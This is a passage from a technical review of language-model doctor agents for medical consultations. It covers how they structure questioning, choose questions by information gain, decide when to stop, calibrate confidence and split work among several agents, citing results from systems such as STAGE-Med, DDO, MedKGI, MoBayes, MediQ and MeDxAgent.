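Freezing the note prevents an early hypothesis from shaping the evidence, but it also prevents the doctor from asking a question that occurs to it only after seeing a result, like the one about past operations. Aegle's required fields include past medical history, so it would probably have collected that fact, but a less standard question would be harder to anticipate.

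Chen and colleagues also tried replacing Aegle's own questions with a fixed template from a textbook on history-taking. Consultations became much longer and the reasoning scores fell. A textbook list therefore seems to work better when the system can choose questions from it than when it must follow the whole list. Protocols that specify every step are the most restrictive. In *Multi-agent Self-triage System with Medical Flowcharts* (2025), three agents find the right American Medical Association flowchart and take the patient through it. The system's path is easy to check, but the system only covers complaints that have a flowchart.

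Real patients may also be harder to keep within a phase than simulated ones. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Irregular State Transitions through Belief Estimation in Online Medical Consultation*, compared 16 collections of medical dialogue and found that patients raised a new concern unprompted in an average of 17.8% of their turns in real online consultations, against 7.6% in simulated ones. Disruption by the patient, the third cause given by Wang and colleagues, is therefore probably a bigger problem in practice than in their tests. They give one example of the doctor agent staying on course but don't measure how often it does.

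Lu and colleagues' system, PRISM, estimates the probability of each possible consultation stage at every turn and picks the likeliest, so a change of subject can move it to another stage. It then chooses an action from that stage's list and a more specific question under that action. PRISM agreed with the annotated next step in 76.4% of cases, against 54.0% for the best general model, but it had an advantage because its training used the same hospital protocol as the annotations. Telling the other models only the correct stage also brought their questions closer to the real doctors' questions, for all ten systems tested. The study measured agreement with what doctors asked, so it cannot show whether patients would have received better diagnoses.

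The benefit of imposed structure may shrink as models improve. In *ClinVerse* (2026), three doctor agents already moved from questions to tests to a diagnosis, and GPT-5.6-Luna did so fairly smoothly. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Output Discipline Sets the Floor*, made models check every candidate diagnosis against every finding before concluding. This helped a model that often failed to finish its answers but lowered the scores of models that already answered reliably. The study's cases came from traditional Chinese medicine and gave all the findings at once, so the result may not carry over to consultations.

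### Dividing actions by type of evidence

*STAGE-Med* (Li, Pu and colleagues, 2026) restricts actions by agent rather than by phase. In a council of three specialists, one may only ask about medical history, another may only order laboratory tests and the third may only order imaging. They share a record of everything requested and found, along with the five most likely diagnoses so far. A fourth agent, the global agent, works separately with its own record and may take any action, so that it can explore possibilities that fall between the specialists' areas.

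Li and colleagues say that clinical guidelines define these areas. They cite a 2015 report by the US National Academies on how clinicians gather diagnostic information, which supports a division by type of evidence but does not prescribe tests for particular diseases. In practice, the restriction is a short instruction in each specialist's prompt, such as to order the single most useful imaging study.

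At the end, the system merges the council's five diagnoses with the global agent's five. A disease in position r on a list earns 1/(60 + r) points, and the system adds its points from both lists. A disease in third place on both earns 2/63, or about 0.032, while one in first place on a single list earns 1/61, or about 0.016. With lists this short, any disease on both lists scores higher than any disease on only one.

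The test used 500 admissions from MIMIC-IV, a database of records from a Boston hospital. All agents ran on Qwen2.5-72B and could take at most six steps each. An answer counted as correct if any of the five final diagnoses fell in the same category as the main discharge diagnosis. Li and colleagues scored the answers with a fine set of 1,910 disease categories and a coarse set of 238, then averaged the two results.

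| Doctor agents | Fine categories | Average of fine and coarse |
|---|---|---|
| Main complaint only, no questions | 20.8% | 31.4% |
| Three unrestricted agents | 26.0% | 35.5% |
| Four unrestricted agents | 29.8% | 38.3% |
| Council alone | 28.8% | 38.4% |
| Global agent alone | 25.8% | 34.5% |
| STAGE-Med | 33.8% | 43.6% |

The fairest comparison is with four unrestricted agents, which have the same total number of steps. In the fine categories, STAGE-Med was right in 36 cases that they got wrong, and wrong in 16 that they got right. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and STAGE-Med also processed 46% less text. But the restrictions account for only part of the gain. The council beat three unrestricted agents by 2.9 points, and adding the global agent brought another 5.2. Li and colleagues didn't test an unrestricted council alongside a global agent, so the benefit may come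 largely from combining two independent opinions.

The doctor agents in STAGE-Med ask for information, but there is little conversation. One examiner agent plays both the patient and the hospital's results system, answering from the records of the first day in hospital and reporting when a test wasn't done. The doctor agents can reply only with a single question or order, so they never have to explain a test or deal with a worried patient. The questions were still useful. With only the history specialist, the system averaged 36.8%, 5.4 points more than with the main complaint alone, but with only the laboratory specialist it scored 27.8%, less than with no tests.

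The examiner agent also removes disease names from its replies, but it still named the disease eight times in 500 test requests, 100 of which were designed to draw out the diagnosis. This check counts only names. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (2026) found that diagnosis is much easier from the text of a finished case than from the structured information available on arrival, and that filtering out disease names cannot fix this. Some of that advantage may come from history that a doctor could have obtained at the bedside. STAGE-Med uses only first-day records, which should reduce the problem, provided nobody wrote them up later with the diagnosis in mind.

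## Choosing the next question and deciding when to stop

Phases and menus narrow the doctor agent's options, but it still has to choose among many questions and decide when it has asked enough. Probability theory offers rules for both decisions, but they require numbers that language models don't reliably supply. Existing systems differ mainly in where they get those numbers.

### Updating the differential diagnosis

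Bayes' rule gives the probability of each disease after an answer. Diseases that made the answer likely gain probability, and diseases that made it unlikely lose it. For a disease D and an answer a, the rule is

P(D | a) = P(a | D) × P(D) / P(a)

P(D) is the probability of the disease before the answer. P(a | D), the likelihood, is the probability that a patient with the disease would give that answer. P(a) is the overall probability of the answer, calculated by multiplying P(D) by P(a | D) for each disease on the list and adding the results.

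Suppose three diseases have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A patient with the first disease would say yes to question A with probability 0.9, and a patient with either of the others would do so with probability 0.2. If the patient says yes, multiplying each disease's probability by the probability of a yes given that disease gives 0.45, 0.06 and 0.04, which add up to 0.55. Dividing each product by 0.55 gives new probabilities of 0.82, 0.11 and 0.07.

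### What a question is worth

The doctor agent has to choose a question before it knows the answer, so it needs to compare the possible answers in advance. Entropy measures how much uncertainty a list of probabilities contains. It is zero when one disease is certain and highest when all are equally likely, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. For diseases with probabilities p,

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

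The expected information gain of a question is the amount by which entropy should fall, on average, once the patient replies. It is the current entropy minus the entropy after each possible answer, weighted by how likely that answer is:

Gain = H(now) − [P(yes) × H(after yes) + P(no) × H(after no)]

Now add question B, to which patients with the three diseases would say yes with probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5.

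| Situation | Disease 1 | Disease 2 | Disease 3 | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any question | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.49 |
| Yes to A | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.86 |
| No to A | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.37 |
| Yes to B | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 1.44 |
| No to B | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 1.53 |

Question A is expected to reduce the agent's uncertainty by 1.49 − (0.55 × 0.86 + 0.45 × 1.37), or about 0.40 bits, and B by less than 0.01. The patient has a 55% chance of saying yes to each question, so the difference comes entirely from how strongly the answer depends on the disease. If the patient answers no to B, the agent becomes slightly less certain.

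Later questions have less uncertainty left to remove, so *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026), which scores models in a game of twenty questions, divides the information gain by the current entropy. On this scale, question A removes 27% of the uncertainty. The study also measures how much of the probability rests on candidates for which a question has no clear answer. This also matters in consultations, where patients can't always answer. If the patient has only a 40% chance of being able to answer question A, and not knowing is equally likely with every disease, its expected information gain is 0.16 bits.

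The rule also looks only one question ahead, so it can miss a question that reveals little itself but makes a later question more informative. It ignores how much harm a missed disease would do. A question that settles whether the patient has a dangerous disease that has a 2% probability gives only 0.14 bits of information, so an agent following the rule would ask question A first. Gorry's programs included penalties for wrong diagnoses and the cost of tests, but the basic formula contains neither.

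### When the probabilities come from a language model

Some language models are fairly good at picking informative questions without explicitly calculating information gain. *Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?* (2026) measured the information gain of yes/no questions in a geography guessing game and found that models with stronger reasoning chose better ones, especially early in the game. The game has a known set of candidates and a definite answer to each question about them, but in medicine a model has to estimate how often patients with a disease have a symptom. Errors in those estimates change which question looks best.

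If a model puts the likelihoods for question A at 0.7, 0.4 and 0.4, the calculated gain drops from 0.40 bits to 0.07. Overconfident starting probabilities of 0.9, 0.06 and 0.04 also lower it, to 0.16 bits, so an overconfident agent has less reason to ask anything. Rounding likelihoods to certainty causes a different error. With the original starting probabilities, if the model rounds the 0.9 likelihood of a yes under the first disease up to 1, a no rules that disease out permanently, although its probability should still be 0.11.

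The usual calculation also assumes that answers are independent once the disease is known. If the agent rewords question A, asks it again and treats the second yes as fresh evidence, the probability of the first disease rises from 0.82 to 0.95, although the agent has learned nothing new.

Uncertainty of Thoughts (Hu and colleagues, 2024) has the language model plan its questions by expected information gain. *DDO* (Jia, Jia and colleagues, 2025) tested a faster version that drops a disease as soon as the patient denies a key symptom. Across four models, this version asked an average of 0.1 to 2.2 questions. On a list of 27 diseases, its accuracy was 23.0% to 34.6%, while the same models scored 45.7% to 49.5% with a plain prompt. The low accuracy probably has more to do with the aggressive pruning than with the use of information gain.

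### A learned policy for asking

In DDO, Jia and colleagues treat asking about symptoms and naming the disease as separate problems, and they train a small component for each. DDO does not calculate information gain. Its agents share a memory of the symptoms confirmed or denied so far, the current confidence in each disease, and a table from the training records showing how often each symptom occurs in each disease. Each turn has four steps.

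First, the diagnosis agent considers each disease on the list separately. It reads the patient's symptoms and that disease's symptom frequencies, and has to answer True or False. The system then looks at the scores the model gave to those two words, l_T and l_F, and converts them into a confidence between 0 and 1:

confidence = exp(l_T / τ) / [exp(l_T / τ) + exp(l_F / τ)]

The constant τ controls how far a difference in scores pushes the confidence towards 0 or 1. An adapter, a small set of extra weights trained on partial consultations with known diagnoses, helps the model tell similar diseases apart.

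Second, the policy agent proposes several symptoms to ask about, choosing only from those linked to the three to five leading diseases. It is a small neural network, not a language model. It learned by trial and error, with rewards for asking about symptoms the patient had, for moving the true disease up the list and for a correct final diagnosis.

Third, the inquiry agent, a language model, picks one of the proposals. If one disease is clearly the most likely, it chooses a typical symptom of that disease. Otherwise, it chooses the symptom most closely related to what the patient has reported. It can also reject all the proposals and request new ones.

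Fourth, the patient agent replies, and the system adds the answer to the shared memory for the next round.

In the first of its two strategies, the inquiry agent tries to confirm the leading disease by asking about its typical symptoms. But a symptom may be just as typical of the closest rival, in which case the answer doesn't help distinguish the two. The strategy is therefore weak by the standard of information gain, and it may encourage anchoring.

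Jia and colleagues tested DDO on three sets of Chinese medical records, one from online consultations (DXY) and two from electronic records (GMD and CMD). The table shows accuracy for the Qwen2.5-14B version, limited to ten questions. HAIformer is a specialised neural network from 2024 that does not use a language model.

| Record set | Diseases on the list | DDO before any question | DDO after questions | Qwen2.5-14B with a plain prompt | HAIformer |
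|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DXY | 5 | 66.3% | 94.2% | 53.8% | 88.5% |
| GMD | 12 | 67.8% | 80.3% | 61.1% | 90.4% |
| CMD | 27 | 65.3% | 68.6% | 45.7% | 70.9% |

DDO clearly beat the plain prompt, but questioning helped much less with 27 diseases than with five. HAIformer did better than DDO on two of the three datasets and asked two to four questions on average, while DDO asked about ten. Jia and colleagues argue that DDO's advantage over networks like HAIformer is that it needs far less training and gives its reasons.

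Parts of the system were removed one at a time from the version on the smaller Qwen2.5-7B to see which mattered. Without the policy agent, accuracy on DXY fell from 87.5% to 77.7%, so the learned proposals were better than the language model's own choices. Without the adapter, accuracy fell from 63.6% to 54.2% on CMD but hardly changed on the other two datasets.

The patient agent probably makes these results look better than they are. It has access to the true disease, and when the record doesn't mention a symptom, it answers based on how typical the symptom is of that disease. In the one consultation Jia and colleagues print, for a child with pneumonia, the agent inferred eight of its ten answers this way. For example, it reported vomiting, although only 38% of the pneumonia patients in the training records vomited. The doctor's side of the system uses a table of symptom frequencies from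 the same training records, so the patient's invented answers tend to fit that table.

DDO can diagnose only the diseases on its list and ask only about symptoms that appear in the records. In DXY, which has five diseases, a patient with any other disease would still get one of those five diagnoses. This may be acceptable in a clinic that treats a narrow range of complaints, but not where a hospital first assesses incoming patients.

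### Questions from a knowledge graph

A knowledge graph stores facts as links between named things, such as a disease and its symptoms. *MedKGI* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) uses PrimeKG, a knowledge graph covering about 17,000 diseases, to choose questions without a short fixed list.

At each turn, the language model proposes a differential diagnosis, which worked best with five diseases. The system finds these diseases in the graph, allowing for spelling errors and different names, and collects the symptoms linked to them. It then calculates each symptom's expected information gain and gives the symptoms with the highest gain to the doctor agent, which words the question. The system keeps a structured record of the findings so that the agent doesn't have to search the whole conversation.

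The graph shows which symptoms go with which diseases, but not how often. MedKGI therefore gives every symptom of a disease the same likelihood, whether nearly every patient has it or only a few do. That likelihood is one divided by the number of symptoms linked to the disease. If question A asked about a symptom that the graph linked only to the first disease, and that disease had ten symptoms, the likelihood would be 0.1 instead of 0.9, and the calculated gain would be 0.05 bits. The order of the questions may still be sensible, because a symptom linked to only one candidate disease will often score higher than one linked to all of them.

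The starting probabilities are also rough. The system bases them on how close each disease's name is in meaning to the patient's symptoms, and ignores how common the disease is. It then updates on those same symptoms, so it appears to count them twice. Wang, Sheng and colleagues themselves warn that equal likelihoods and the assumption of independence may lead to poor questions when diseases differ by complex patterns of symptoms.

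Even so, MedKGI did well in tests adapted from AgentClinic. With Qwen3-8B, it diagnosed 69.8% of exam cases correctly, taking an average of 9.1 turns out of a possible 20. AgentClinic's own doctor agent scored 59.4% in 11.3 turns, and DDO scored 61.3% in 17.3. Judging by the percentages, there were probably only 106 cases, so MedKGI's lead over DDO was nine cases. With Llama 3.1 8B, its lead over the next best method was one case.

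MedKGI's accuracy dropped to 31.1% when it chose symptoms from the graph at random, and was 47.2% when it chose the symptoms with the most links. These results support choosing by information gain, but it's less clear how much the graph itself contributes. Without the graph, MedKGI scored 44.3%, well below AgentClinic's much simpler agent, so removing the graph may have broken other parts of the system.

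### Doing the arithmetic outside the model

*MoBayes* (Kesmen, Elhassan and colleagues, 2026) does all the calculation in a program separate from the language model. The program holds a table of how often each finding occurs in each disease, and the language model has no access to these probabilities. At each turn, the program picks the question with the highest expected information gain, and the language model puts it into words. The language model then translates the patient's reply into a value and one of five labels, from very likely to very unlikely. The program gives "I think I had a fever" less weight than a plain yes.

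On 100 artificial patients from DDXPlus, a dataset with 49 diseases, MoBayes was right 82% of the time using GPT-5.4-nano, a small model. The same model alone, prompted to reason by Bayes' rule, was right 60% of the time. But MoBayes had a large advantage because its probability table, built from a million other patients in the same dataset, was almost exactly right for the test patients.

The result on AgentClinic's exam cases is a better indication of how MoBayes performs without such data. A language model wrote the table for those cases, and MoBayes scored 70%, compared with 80% for the best version of MEDDxAgent, a system of several cooperating agents. MoBayes is also limited to the diseases in its table, and it can't use anything the patient volunteers beyond what it asked.

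### Answering or asking

*MediQ* (Li, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) concentrates on whether to ask a question at all, while the methods above concentrate on what to ask. At each turn, the doctor agent either answers or abstains, meaning that it withholds the diagnosis and asks a question. Li and colleagues turned exam questions and 140 dermatology cases into consultations. The doctor agent starts with the patient's age, sex and main complaint, plus the multiple-choice question it must answer.

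The table gives the accuracy of two 2024 models on the exam questions. Current models would score higher.

| Condition | Llama 3 70B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Opening information, no questions allowed | 58.5% | 45.6% |
| Prompt to ask or answer | 55.1% | 42.2% |
| Best confidence method | 60.9% | 50.2% |
| Full-information ceiling | 84.7% | 55.8% |

Simply telling the models that they could ask questions lowered their accuracy by an average of 11.3% in relative terms across four models and both sets of cases. In most cases the models asked nothing. When they did ask, they often repeated themselves or asked for facts that the record didn't contain. Removing repeated questions from GPT-3.5's consultations and rewriting the dialogue as a paragraph raised accuracy by 5.7 points, to slightly above its score without questions. The questions had therefore brought in useful facts, but the model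 had trouble using them in conversational form.

The better versions have a separate step in which the model rates its confidence before it decides. Li, Balachandran and colleagues tried a number from 0 to 1, a yes or no, and a five-point scale from very unconfident to very confident. The choice of format made little difference, but having the model write out its reasons helped with all three. Averaging several ratings helped only if the model also gave reasons. The best version combined the five-point scale, written reasons and three repeated ratings.

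This version reportedly closed 51.2% of the gap between the score with only the opening information and the score with full information. By the scores in the table, GPT-3.5 closed a little under half of its gap, and Llama 3 70B closed only about 9%. GPT-3.5 scored low even with full information, so its larger percentage amounts to fewer than five points.

The written reasons improved the questions more than they improved the timing. They brought little benefit unless they were passed to the step that writes the question, which could then ask about the missing information they identified. In one example, the model noted that the patient had not mentioned liver disease and then asked about yellow skin and dark urine.

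Kesmen and colleagues reran the MediQ method in 2026 with GPT-5.4-nano. On the DDXPlus patients, it was right 43% of the time when it had to give a final answer, compared with 52% for a simple prompt to reason step by step. MediQ was designed for multiple-choice questions and may not suit a list of dozens of diseases.

### Rules for stopping

The simplest rule is a fixed limit on turns. It guarantees that the consultation ends and makes systems easy to compare, but it doesn't adapt to the patient. DDO can stop early, but it used nearly all of its ten questions on every set of records, so in practice it runs on a fixed limit. In MediQ, asking a fixed number of questions helped up to a point, but accuracy fell as the number grew further. *CaRT* (2025) trained a small model to recognise when it had asked enough. It diagnosed more accurately than a model that stopped after a set number of questions,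 including on dermatology cases unlike those in its training.

Another option is to let the model stop when it judges that it is ready to answer. *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* found that most first answers come within two turns, but that models differ widely. In cases with nine pieces of information, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave its first answer after 6.5 pieces on average, and 90.1% of those answers were correct. GPT-5-mini answered after 3.7 pieces, with 80.4% correct. Med42-70B, an open medical model, always answered at the first opportunity and was right in 40.7% of cases, although it reached 90.7% with the full case.

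A model that waits for more evidence may never give a diagnosis. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave no answer in 22.0% of cases, even after seeing all the evidence, and its accuracy figure excludes these cases. If they count as failures, its first answers were right in about 70% of all cases, compared with about 79% for GPT-5-mini. Which model is better depends on what happens to the patients without a diagnosis. If a doctor sees them, abstaining may be safer.

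The kind of evidence also affects when models stop. In 249 cases that included laboratory results, the same study changed only the position of those results. When they came second out of ten, GPT-5-mini gave its first answer at that point in 75.0% of cases, compared with 13.9% when they came in the middle and 8.3% when they came at the end. A blood test seems to prompt the model to answer even when it doesn't settle the diagnosis. This is a particular risk for doctor agents, which can order a blood test at any time.

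A confidence threshold makes the stopping rule explicit. MoBayes requires a minimum number of turns, then gives a diagnosis as soon as its confidence in one disease passes the threshold. If none does before the turn limit, it abstains. Raising the threshold produces fewer but more accurate diagnoses. With GPT-5.4-nano on the 100 DDXPlus patients, it diagnosed about 96% and was right for 85% of those. A clinic could set the threshold high if a wrong diagnosis would be dangerous, or low if it only needs to sort patients into queues. But a single threshold for the leading disease doesn't account for how dangerous the alternatives are.

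In *KnowGuard*, Dang, Chen and colleagues (2025) use outside evidence to help a model decide whether to ask another question or answer, because models tend to overrate their first answers. Their system searches a knowledge graph built from more than 300 World Health Organization guidelines for facts related to the patient's latest reply. It ranks these facts, partly by how well they fit the patient's age group and other characteristics, and gives the model the highest-ranked ones before it decides. Dang, Chen and colleagues report an accuracy gain of 3.93% over the best earlier methods, with 7.27 fewer turns on average.

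The third kind of rule stops the consultation when opinions agree, which in MedKGI means agreement over time. When the differential diagnosis has stayed the same for several turns, MedKGI prompts the doctor agent to look for a finding that could disprove the leading diagnosis, and it ends the consultation only if there is none. This is a sensible guard against anchoring, since an agent anchored on an early diagnosis would also keep the same list.

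Other systems compare several answers to the same question or wait for several agents to agree. Agreement is good evidence only if the answers are independent. Ren, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs*, give the example of a patient who reports only a fever. The cause could be flu, a cold or pneumonia, but a model trained on far more text about flu may answer flu every time. Agents that run on the same model are likely to share this bias, and their agreement may reflect little else.

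### How well confidence matches accuracy

A threshold works as intended only if the confidence is calibrated, meaning that diagnoses with a confidence of 80% are right about 80% of the time. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* tested calibration on 2,487 US exam questions. All the models were overconfident. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was below 10 percentage points for GPT-4o, but above 40 for the smallest model, Phi-3-Mini. The probability a model assigned to its chosen answer was generally a better guide to accuracy than the confidence it stated in words, though the difference was small for GPT-4o.

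Consultations are harder because the doctor agent writes the name of a disease instead of picking a letter. Ren and colleagues give an example in which a model wrongly diagnosed anticholinergic toxicity, a poisoning caused by certain drugs. The model wrote the name in five pieces. It was unsure about the first, "Ant", but the rest were then easy to predict, so the average probability of 0.754 mostly measured how predictable the spelling was. DDO avoids this problem by having the model answer True or False for each disease. Before any extra training, Jia and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B on the same symptoms from the 27-disease set with both methods. It was right 54.2% of the time when it answered True or False, and 39.4% when it had to state a number for each disease.

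Ren and colleagues compared 27 ways of measuring confidence while they released each case in stages, from a single sentence to the whole record. Accuracy rose steadily with the amount of information, but confidence often did not. Methods that worked on one set of cases failed on another. Ren and colleagues argue that medical confidence has to reflect both whether the diagnosis fits the facts and whether there are enough facts. For example, a patient with stomach pain and a fever may have food poisoning, but the same facts also fit appendicitis, so they are not enough to choose between the two.

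The MedConf method looks up the expected symptoms of a proposed diagnosis in medical texts and grades each one by importance. The model then marks each symptom as supported, missing or contradicted by what the patient has said, and rates its confidence in the diagnosis from 0 to 100. For a patient with stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever, it gave appendicitis a confidence of 30 because decisive symptoms were missing.

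They used four of the methods as stopping rules in simulated consultations, with the agent asking questions until its confidence passed a threshold.

| Source of the confidence | Average utterances | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability of the words in the diagnosis | 5.2 | 24% |
| Agreement among repeated answers | 18.0 | 30% |
| Number stated by the model | 25.0 | 36% |
| MedConf | 17.8 | 36% |

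The first method stopped far too early. MedConf was as accurate as stated confidence, with about 30% fewer utterances. Different thresholds would have changed both columns, so the table doesn't show that one source of confidence is always better. Agreement and MedConf are the easiest to compare because their consultations were almost the same length. Of the two, MedConf was six points more accurate.

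MedConf is still a weak guide to whether any one patient's diagnosis is correct. Given a random correct diagnosis and a random incorrect one, it assigns the correct one higher confidence 67% to 80% of the time, depending on the model and the cases, compared with 50% by chance. Its much higher correlations with accuracy, of 0.94 and above, compare averages at the six stages of information. They show that confidence rises as more is known about a case, which is useful, but they are little help in judging whether a particular diagnosis is right.

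The ranking of models depends on the measure. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models* compared Claude and Gemini on four autoimmune diseases that cause blisters in the mouth. Claude had a better Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (0.047 against 0.056). Gemini had a much better expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy (0.083 against 0.251). The Brier score also depends on how well a model separates right answers from wrong ones, so a model can do well on it even when its stated percentages are off.

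If the percentages are off in a consistent way, a designer can correct for that by setting the threshold from past cases. *Adaptive Stopping for Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a general-purpose method that uses cases with known answers to set a separate threshold for each turn. It divides the permitted errors among the turns, and its final output can be a set of possible answers instead of one. For a doctor agent, the past cases would have to resemble the patients it will meet, and a threshold set on simulated patients may not work for real ones.

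## Splitting the doctor's work among several agents

Even with a menu of questions or a confidence threshold, a single doctor agent still has to ask questions, remember the answers, weigh possible diseases and decide when to stop. Many systems divide this work among several agents, each with its own instructions. These agents often run on the same model, as the five panel roles in the hand-sanitizer case did. When they do, the split adds no medical knowledge and changes only what the model reads and has to produce at each step.

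### Reasons to divide the doctor

The simplest division assigns questioning and diagnosis, which are already separate phases of the consultation, to different agents. An agent that can only ask questions cannot end the consultation early, and the diagnosis agent can judge the findings without having to choose the next question.

Specialist agents should widen the differential diagnosis, because a model told to act as a kidney specialist will probably list kidney diseases that it would leave out as a general doctor. Hospitals do something similar when doctors from several departments discuss a difficult patient.

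A summariser condenses the conversation, which after 15 turns is full of repeated questions and vague replies. In the MediQ experiments, GPT-3.5 gave better answers when its conversations were rewritten as tidy paragraphs. Another agent can have the sole task of listing the facts that nobody has asked about, so that the question agent can ask about them.

### Why agents on one model share errors

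Suppose three agents are each wrong in 30% of cases. If their errors were independent, all three would be wrong in 2.7% of cases (0.3³), and a majority vote would be wrong in 21.6%. If they always made the same errors, the vote would be wrong in 30% of cases, no better than one agent.

Copies of one model learned from the same text, so they have the same gaps and habits. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) measured how often copies make mistakes together in Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Three copies of a Claude model were all wrong at once 4.7 to 18.6 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent, and three copies of GPT-5.4-mini 3.5 times as often. The ratio may be different in diagnosis, but the cause is the same. Using different models only partly helps. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models also tend to make the same mistakes,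 especially if they come from the same developer or are individually accurate.

Giving each copy a different role may not make them independent either. *AI Consilium* (2026) points out that most such medical "specialists" are prompts, with no special training and no outside check of their competence. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) examined six medical multi-agent systems on 14,400 cases. In 42.7% of cases, an agent failed to use the specialist knowledge its role called for. In 98.4%, agents repeated their initial views during the discussion instead of going back to the evidence. An automated auditor made these judgments and was somewhat stricter than the medical experts who checked it, so the true rates are probably a little lower.

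### MeDxAgent before and after turn 10

Sanghvi and colleagues built MeDxAgent one part at a time and measured how each part changed its performance on MeDxBench, where the patient agent replies "I don't know" if the case description doesn't contain the answer. Most developers report results only for the finished system, so this is unusually good evidence of what each agent contributes.

The starting design has two agents. The question agent reads the conversation and asks one question. After each reply, the diagnosis agent lists three diseases, each with a confidence from 0 to 100, but the question agent never sees this list. The consultation ends when one disease reaches 95, or after 20 turns, and the system then gives the diagnosis with the highest confidence.

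The full system adds a summariser, a group of ten doctors, a knowledge graph and an evidence-gap finder. Their work changes at turn 10.

| Part | Turns 1 to 9 | From turn 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Question agent | Asks for age and sex, then asks broad questions about missing facts | Asks what would best separate the three leading diagnoses |
| Summariser | Rewrites the conversation as a short case description | Does the same |
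| Diagnosis | One general agent lists three diseases | Nine specialists and a general physician each list three, and a selector reduces the 30 to three |
| Knowledge graph | Not in use | Supplies the three diseases that match the most symptoms |
| Evidence-gap finder | Lists missing general facts, such as temperature and blood pressure | Also lists what would support or rule out each leading diagnosis |

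The selector's instructions forbid a simple vote, because one relevant specialist should outweigh five irrelevant ones. Another selector then combines the group's three diseases with the three from the graph. From turn 10, the doctor's side makes about 15 model calls per turn, compared with two in the starting version.

Sanghvi and colleagues print one consultation in full, with a 59-year-old prisoner who has HIV, abdominal pain and jaundice. At turn 11, he reported a raised level of the antibody IgG4, a thickening where the bile ducts leave the liver, and a biopsy showing IgG4-related disease. The group of doctors ranked IgG4-related disease of the bile ducts first, with 95% confidence. The graph listed that disease and two related ones, including an inflammatory mass in the liver. The final selector kept the bile-duct disease first, at 90%. The evidence-gap finder then asked for a scan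 of the bile ducts and a tumour marker. The question agent asked the patient about both, but he didn't know the results.

At turn 17, the patient said that an ultrasound had found a mass consistent with the inflammatory disease of the liver. The system ranked that disease first and correctly gave it as the final diagnosis. But the patient had already named it at turn 6, when the question agent asked about his medical history. The case description covers two episodes of illness, and the patient agent reported the diagnosis from the file as if it were part of his past. The example shows how the agents pass work to one another, but their skill contributed little to the correct answer.

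### The timing of questions about rival diagnoses

The table gives the average accuracy with GPT-4o as the model. Each group of versions builds on the best version from the group before.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Question agent and diagnosis agent | 47.1% |
| Adding age and sex first, and a count of remaining turns | 51.7% |
| The same, without early stopping | 51.6% |
| Adding questions about rival diagnoses from turn 2 | 34.7% |
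| From turn 5 | 50.4% |
| From turn 10 | 52.8% |
| Adding only the summariser | 54.9% |
| Adding only the ten doctors | 51.1% |
| Adding only the knowledge graph | 51.7% |
| Adding only the evidence-gap finder | 50.6% |
| All four (MeDxAgent) | 57.4% |
| GPT-4o with the full case description | 66.8% |

MeDxAgent closed 52.3% of the gap between the starting version and the full-information ceiling. This figure is based on plain averages of five collections, so 200 short vignettes count as much as nearly 1,500 US exam questions. If every case is weighted equally, the scores are about 46% for the starting version, 56% for the full system and 68% for the ceiling, and the system closes about 45% of the gap.

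Some of the gain came from requiring the question agent to begin by asking for age and sex. This simple change alone raised accuracy by 2.7 points. In 39 cases involving children, the starting version had treated the patient as an adult and missed childhood diseases.

The most striking result is the effect of timing. In information-gain theory, the best questions are those that separate rival diagnoses, but starting to ask them at turn 2 lowered the score by 17 points. A possible reason appears in the printed consultation. After the first turn, the system knew only that the patient was a 59-year-old man in prison, and its leading diagnoses were chronic lung disease, high blood pressure and diabetes. A question agent told to separate these three would have asked about his breathing or blood sugar before it learned that he had jaundice, which would have anchored the consultation on guesses.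 By turn 10, the list of leading diagnoses usually rests on some evidence. Sanghvi and colleagues tried no later starting point, so the best time may be even later.

Removing early stopping made no difference. Sanghvi and colleagues conclude that the 95% threshold is well calibrated and ends consultations only when there is enough evidence. That is possible, but they don't report how often diagnoses made at 95% confidence were right. Another explanation is that the extra turns added little information. When every consultation ran for 20 turns, the patient answered "I don't know" 62.5% of the time.

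### Three agents that hurt alone and helped together

Only the summariser improved accuracy by itself. It adds no facts, so the gain must come from how the model processes the existing ones. Sanghvi and colleagues suggest that a short case description is closer to the medical text in the model's training data than a conversation is.

They blame overconfidence for the loss from the ten doctors. When several doctors name the same disease, the selector's confidence rises and the consultation ends too soon. This is the problem of shared errors again, because the system treats agreement among ten copies of GPT-4o as evidence. The version with the ten doctors left 23.3% of its turns unused, compared with 19.9% without them, but that difference is less than one turn per consultation, which seems too little to explain the whole loss.

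They give the same explanation for the knowledge graph and add that the selector relied too heavily on the graph's suggestions. Their own figures contradict the part about stopping early, since the version with the graph left only 17.6% of its turns unused and so ran slightly longer than the version without it. Overreliance on the graph is a more plausible cause, because the graph matches diseases to symptoms without using test results.

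The evidence-gap finder got more information out of the patient, who said "I don't know" in 57.4% of turns instead of 60.0%. But it tended to ask for evidence that would confirm the leading diagnosis. If that diagnosis was wrong, the system collected more and more detail about the wrong disease.

Sanghvi and colleagues argue that the agents correct one another. The summariser gives the ten doctors and the graph a clearer record, so they produce a wider range of possible diseases. The evidence-gap finder then has several diseases to test instead of only one. The removal tests support the idea that the parts depend on one another. Removing the summariser lowered accuracy to 54.4%, and removing any one of the others lowered it to between 55.5% and 56.0%.

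They also say that the agents' overconfidence balances out when they work together, though they don't claim that this fully solves the problem. Their evidence is that the full system left only 4.2% of its turns unused. But the version with only the summariser left the same share unused, so the summariser alone may have kept confidence down.

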